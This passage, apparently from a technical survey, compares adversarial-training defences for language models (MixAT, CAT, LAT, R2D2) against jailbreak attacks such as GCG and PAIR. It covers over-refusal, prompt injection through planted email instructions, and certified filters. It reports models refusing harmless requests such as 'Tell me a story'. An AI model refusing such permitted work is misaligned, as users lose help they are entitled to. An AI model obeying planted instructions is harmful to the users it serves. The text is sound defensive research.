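*MixAT* compares these methods on Zephyr-7B, which had almost no resistance to begin with. The tests used 40 harmful requests, each in its direct form and under six attacks. "Any" is the share of these requests for which at least one attempt succeeded, including the direct one. "Harmless" is the share of 250 harmless requests that the model answered in a test for over-refusal. All figures except the cost are percentages.

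| Training | GCG | PAIR | Any | Harmless | MMLU | Cost ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 97.5 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 56.2 | |
| R2D2 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 77.5 | 33.6 | 56.1 | 192 |
| CAT | 12.5 | 55.0 | 67.5 | 50.0 | 54.5 | 20 |
| LAT, KL penalty | 45.0 | 85.0 | 97.5 | 93.2 | 55.4 | 8 |
| LAT, ordinary data | 20.0 | 27.5 | 52.5 | 38.4 | 22.9 | 8 |
| Rewordings only | 55.0 | 15.0 | 77.5 | 94.0 | 56.4 | 9 |
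| MixAT | 12.5 | 0.0 | 15.0 | 74.0 | 55.8 | 11 |
| MixAT with GCG | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 56.4 | 55.9 | 80 |

R2D2 stopped every GCG attack, but more than three-quarters of the harmful requests got through in at least one other attempt. It also refused two-thirds of harmless requests, although its MMLU score hardly changed. Xhonneux and colleagues explain that a test like MMLU can miss these refusals because the standard version leaves out the chat template, the markers that normally surround a user's message. R2D2 refuses far more when the template is present. It had also overfitted to the commanding style of its harmful training prompts, so it refused "Tell me a story" but answered some harmful requests phrased in another style.

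The LAT rows may understate the method's performance, because the *MixAT* team had to train these models itself and found them difficult to tune. On Llama-3-8B, at least one attempt succeeded on 40% of requests for the publicly released LAT model and 67.5% for the team's own version. The released model answered only 63.6% of the harmless requests in this test. Sheshadri and colleagues reported 99.8% compliance for their Llama-3 model on a different set of harmless requests, so an over-refusal figure depends heavily on the test.

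With 40 requests, one success changes a rate by 2.5 points, and a measured rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of about 7%. Differences in how teams run an attack can matter even more. Xhonneux and colleagues measured a PAIR success rate of 40% against R2D2 and 10% against their own Zephyr model. *MixAT* reported the reverse order, with 7.5% for R2D2 and 42.5% for the released CAT model.

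### Whether continuous robustness carries over to text

CAT and LAT rely on the assumption that a model trained against small continuous changes will also resist attacks written in real text, but the geometry of the embeddings does not guarantee this. Two embeddings of equal length at right angles are 1.41 times that length apart, while the opponent in CAT can move each one by at most 0.1 times its length. A ball of that radius around one embedding would contain no other token, so even a proof for the whole ball would not cover replacing one word. It would also not cover added tokens, because they make the prompt longer.

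The experiments nevertheless show some transfer. Xhonneux and colleagues found that fine-tuning Gemma with CAPO but without attacks gave no extra robustness, so the embedding attacks were essential. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between losses under continuous attacks and under GCG, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the reported p-value of 0.0075 is consistent with a sample of only four models.

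In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) tested CAT on six models with 100 harmful requests. Each pair in the table gives the percentage before and after training. The win rate is how often a judge model preferred the tested model's answer to an older OpenAI model's on ordinary tasks.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | Win rate |
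|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6 → 12.6 | 64.4 → 7.8 | 76.9 → 36.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6 → 7.4 | 56.0 → 12.2 | 91.0 → 15.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0 → 23.6 | 24.2 → 13.4 | 86.7 → 67.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2 → 3.4 | 41.8 → 5.0 | 86.0 → 45.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2 → 20.6 | 46.2 → 15.2 | 91.1 → 77.1 |
| Gemma-2B | 41.8 → 18.0 | 21.0 → 4.4 | 64.0 → 41.8 |

Attacks made of real text became much less successful, but the models also became much less useful. Mistral-7B's win rate fell by five-sixths. Some of the apparent robustness may therefore come from the models answering every prompt poorly or refusing it.

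Transfer to reworded requests is less reliable. In the *MixAT* tests on Llama-3-8B, CAT reduced GCG's success rate from 47.5% to 7.5%, but PAIR's rose from 67.5% to 70.0%. On Qwen2.5-14B, GCG's success rate fell from 70.0% to 5.0%, and PAIR's only from 82.5% to 72.5%. Fu and Wang found a large improvement against PAIR on a similar Llama model, so the result probably depends on attack strength and training settings.

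Text classifiers can also seem more robust than they are. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, PGD training on embeddings raised a film-review classifier's accuracy under four word- and character-level attacks by 2.1 to 6.3 points, from starting values of 18% to 31%. A version that also normalised the gradients during training seemed far better, with 58.0% accuracy under one attack, compared with 17.8% for the ordinary classifier. Most of this gain was illusory, because the normalisation had made the classifier extremely confident, which made it hard for the attacks to identify helpful changes. Dividing an ordinary classifier's logits by a small constant, which changes none of its predictions, raised its accuracy under the same attack to 54.4%. An attacker can remove most of the apparent protection by rescaling the logits.

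Fu and Wang also offer a theory of why the transfer happens, for a simplified linear version of a transformer, the network design behind most language models. The prompt is a list of N solved regression examples, and the opponent changes the last M of them by up to ρ each. After training with embedding changes of up to ε, the error under attack is at most a constant plus a term proportional to

$$\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}$$

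where the singular values σᵢ measure how much the embedding matrix stretches different directions. For a given matrix, a larger ε lowers this term, which Fu and Wang take as the explanation for CAT's success.

Their solution also shows that adversarial training shrinks the model's predictions. With one input dimension of unit variance, many examples and a fixed embedding weight w, training multiplies the prediction by about w²/(w² + ε²), which is a tenth when w = 1 and ε = 3. The model is harder to manipulate because it responds less to the prompt, much as a chat model that refuses everything is hard to manipulate. The constant in the bound covers the resulting error.

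### Combining real text with continuous changes

*MixAT* starts from real text and adds continuous changes to it. With R(x) for a set of persuasive rewordings of the request, its perturbation set is

$$N(x)=\{E(x')+\delta:\ x'\in R(x),\ \|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon\}$$

By default, half of the training batches use rewordings and half use the original requests, with embedding changes added to both. A simpler variant trains on the union of rewordings and embedding changes, so each batch contains one or the other but not both. On Zephyr-7B, at least one attack succeeded on 22.5% of requests with the union and 15.0% with the default. On Llama-3-8B, the figures were 37.5% and 25.0%. Unions of norm balls for images also leave out combined perturbations.

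The attacks also have to be updated as the model changes during training. When the team generated them all in advance on the original model, the success rate of the combined attacks roughly doubled on both models. Adding GCG searches to a tenth of the training prompts improved robustness further but made training take almost eight times as long.

MixAT still trades usefulness for robustness. After training, Llama-3-8B answered only 40.0% of the harmless requests, down from 98.0%. Because the training changes only a small set of added weights, the developer can adjust this trade-off afterwards by scaling them. On Zephyr-7B, factors between 0.5 and 1 kept good robustness with little loss of usefulness, while factors above 1 caused more refusals. Attackers benefit from retrying, which single-attempt tests don't measure. Sampling ten answers per prompt at higher temperatures barely changed the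 average attack success rate, but it raised the chance of at least one harmful answer.

Fu and Wang modify the embeddings themselves. According to their theory, the embedding matrix's singular values should be neither very large nor very small, so their method, ER-CAT, adds the spread of these values to CAT's loss. On Vicuna-7B, ER-CAT raised the win rate from 36.7% to 65.1%, but GCG's success rate also rose, from 12.6% to 16.4%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the win rate was 29.7%, below CAT's 45.7%. The penalty may not have caused the gains, because ER-CAT also gave the adversarial part of the loss only a fifth of the weight it had in CAT. Varying the strength of the penalty produced no clear trend.

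The training objective averages the loss over requests, which can hide total failure on a few of them. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with WARDEN, a method that lets the opponent attack each training example and also give some examples more weight. A limit on the divergence between the new and old weights stops the opponent from putting all the weight on a single example. Suppose four equally weighted requests have worst-case losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 2.1. Their average is 0.6, but if the opponent can raise the last one's weight to one half, the objective becomes 1.1 and training concentrates on that request.

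### Model size

Mazeika and colleagues compared models of 7 to 70 billion parameters in six families and found no correlation between size and robustness within a family. Robustness differed greatly between families, which suggests that training data and methods matter more than size. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) likewise found that larger models were not consistently more robust without adversarial training. With adversarial training, larger models needed fewer adversarial examples but more computation to reach the same robustness.

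In the *MixAT* tests, at least one of the six attacks succeeded on 15.0% of requests for the trained Qwen model with 14 billion parameters and on 7.5% for the one with 32 billion. The difference is three requests, too few to establish a trend. Training cost about $30 for the smaller model and $53 for the larger. Training against one attack can also weaken a model against others. For the larger model, training on rewordings alone raised the success rate of AutoDAN, another of the six attacks, from 17.5% to 55.0%.

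### Planted instructions

Prompt injection is a different problem, in which the user is honest and the opponent plants an instruction in material that the model reads, such as a web page or an email. If the user asks for a summary of an email that contains the sentence "forward this to everyone", the model should write the summary and ignore the sentence. With u for the user's instruction and d for the outside text, the objective becomes

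$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E\Big[\max_{d'\in N(d)}-\log p_\theta(y\,|\,u,d')\Big]$$

where y is the correct answer to u and N(d) contains the versions of the text with an instruction added. A refusal is now a wrong answer, so refusing everything gives a high loss. Training can still harm usefulness in another way. Users sometimes want the model to follow instructions in a document, for example a form with directions for filling it in, and a model trained to ignore all such text would fail them.

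The perturbation set is clearer in one respect, because the opponent cannot change u. Embedding or activation attacks should therefore change only the positions that hold outside text. But the opponent can write anything there and has no original meaning to preserve, so small changes around existing text approximate the real set even less well than they do for harmful requests.

Models that score text, such as search rankers and the reward models used to train chat models, are also vulnerable to attack. An attacker can insert content into a document to raise its score. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) notes that nobody had previously trained such models to resist inserted content. It combines several kinds of adversarial training and tests whether the robustness extends to attacks not used in training.

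### Certificates for text

A verifier could in principle check every text in a finite perturbation set, but these sets are enormous. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, an opponent could add any of about 10⁹⁰ different 20-token strings to a request.

Allowing only word substitutions gives a smaller set of inputs. If each of ten words in a review has five permitted synonyms, there are about 60 million versions of the review. Interval bounds can cover them all at once by enclosing the embeddings of each word and its synonyms in a box and passing the boxes through the network. These bounds loosen quickly with depth, so the approach suits small classifiers far better than large language models. The proof covers only the listed synonyms, not changes in word order or sentence structure.

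Erase-and-check certifies a filter that screens prompts before they reach the model. It runs the filter on the whole prompt and on each version made by removing between 1 and k tokens from the end, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If an opponent adds at most k tokens to the end of a harmful request, one of these versions is the original request, so the method catches the attack whenever the filter flags the original.

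For k = 20 this takes 21 runs of the filter, and the extra runs also produce false alarms. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts would reject 19% of harmless prompts if its errors were independent. If the opponent can insert tokens anywhere, the number of versions grows much faster, and covering three insertions in a 50-token prompt takes 20,876 runs. The guarantee does not cover rewordings.

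Randomised smoothing can also be applied to tokens. The classifier receives only k randomly chosen tokens out of n, and the final answer is a majority vote over many such selections. An opponent who replaces one token affects only the selections that include it, which are a share k/n of the total. The vote is guaranteed to survive only if the winning share exceeds one half by more than k/n, so each selection must contain less than half the text to certify even one replacement. With 5 of 50 tokens kept, certifying three replacements requires a winning share above 77.6%, which is hard to reach because few requests are recognisable from a tenth of their words.

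*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) applies a similar idea to chat models. Its defence against harmful requests, SmoothLLM, runs the model on randomly altered copies of the prompt. One test uses only two copies, which is too few for a useful certificate, because even if both votes agree, the 99.9% lower confidence bound on the winning share is only about 3%.
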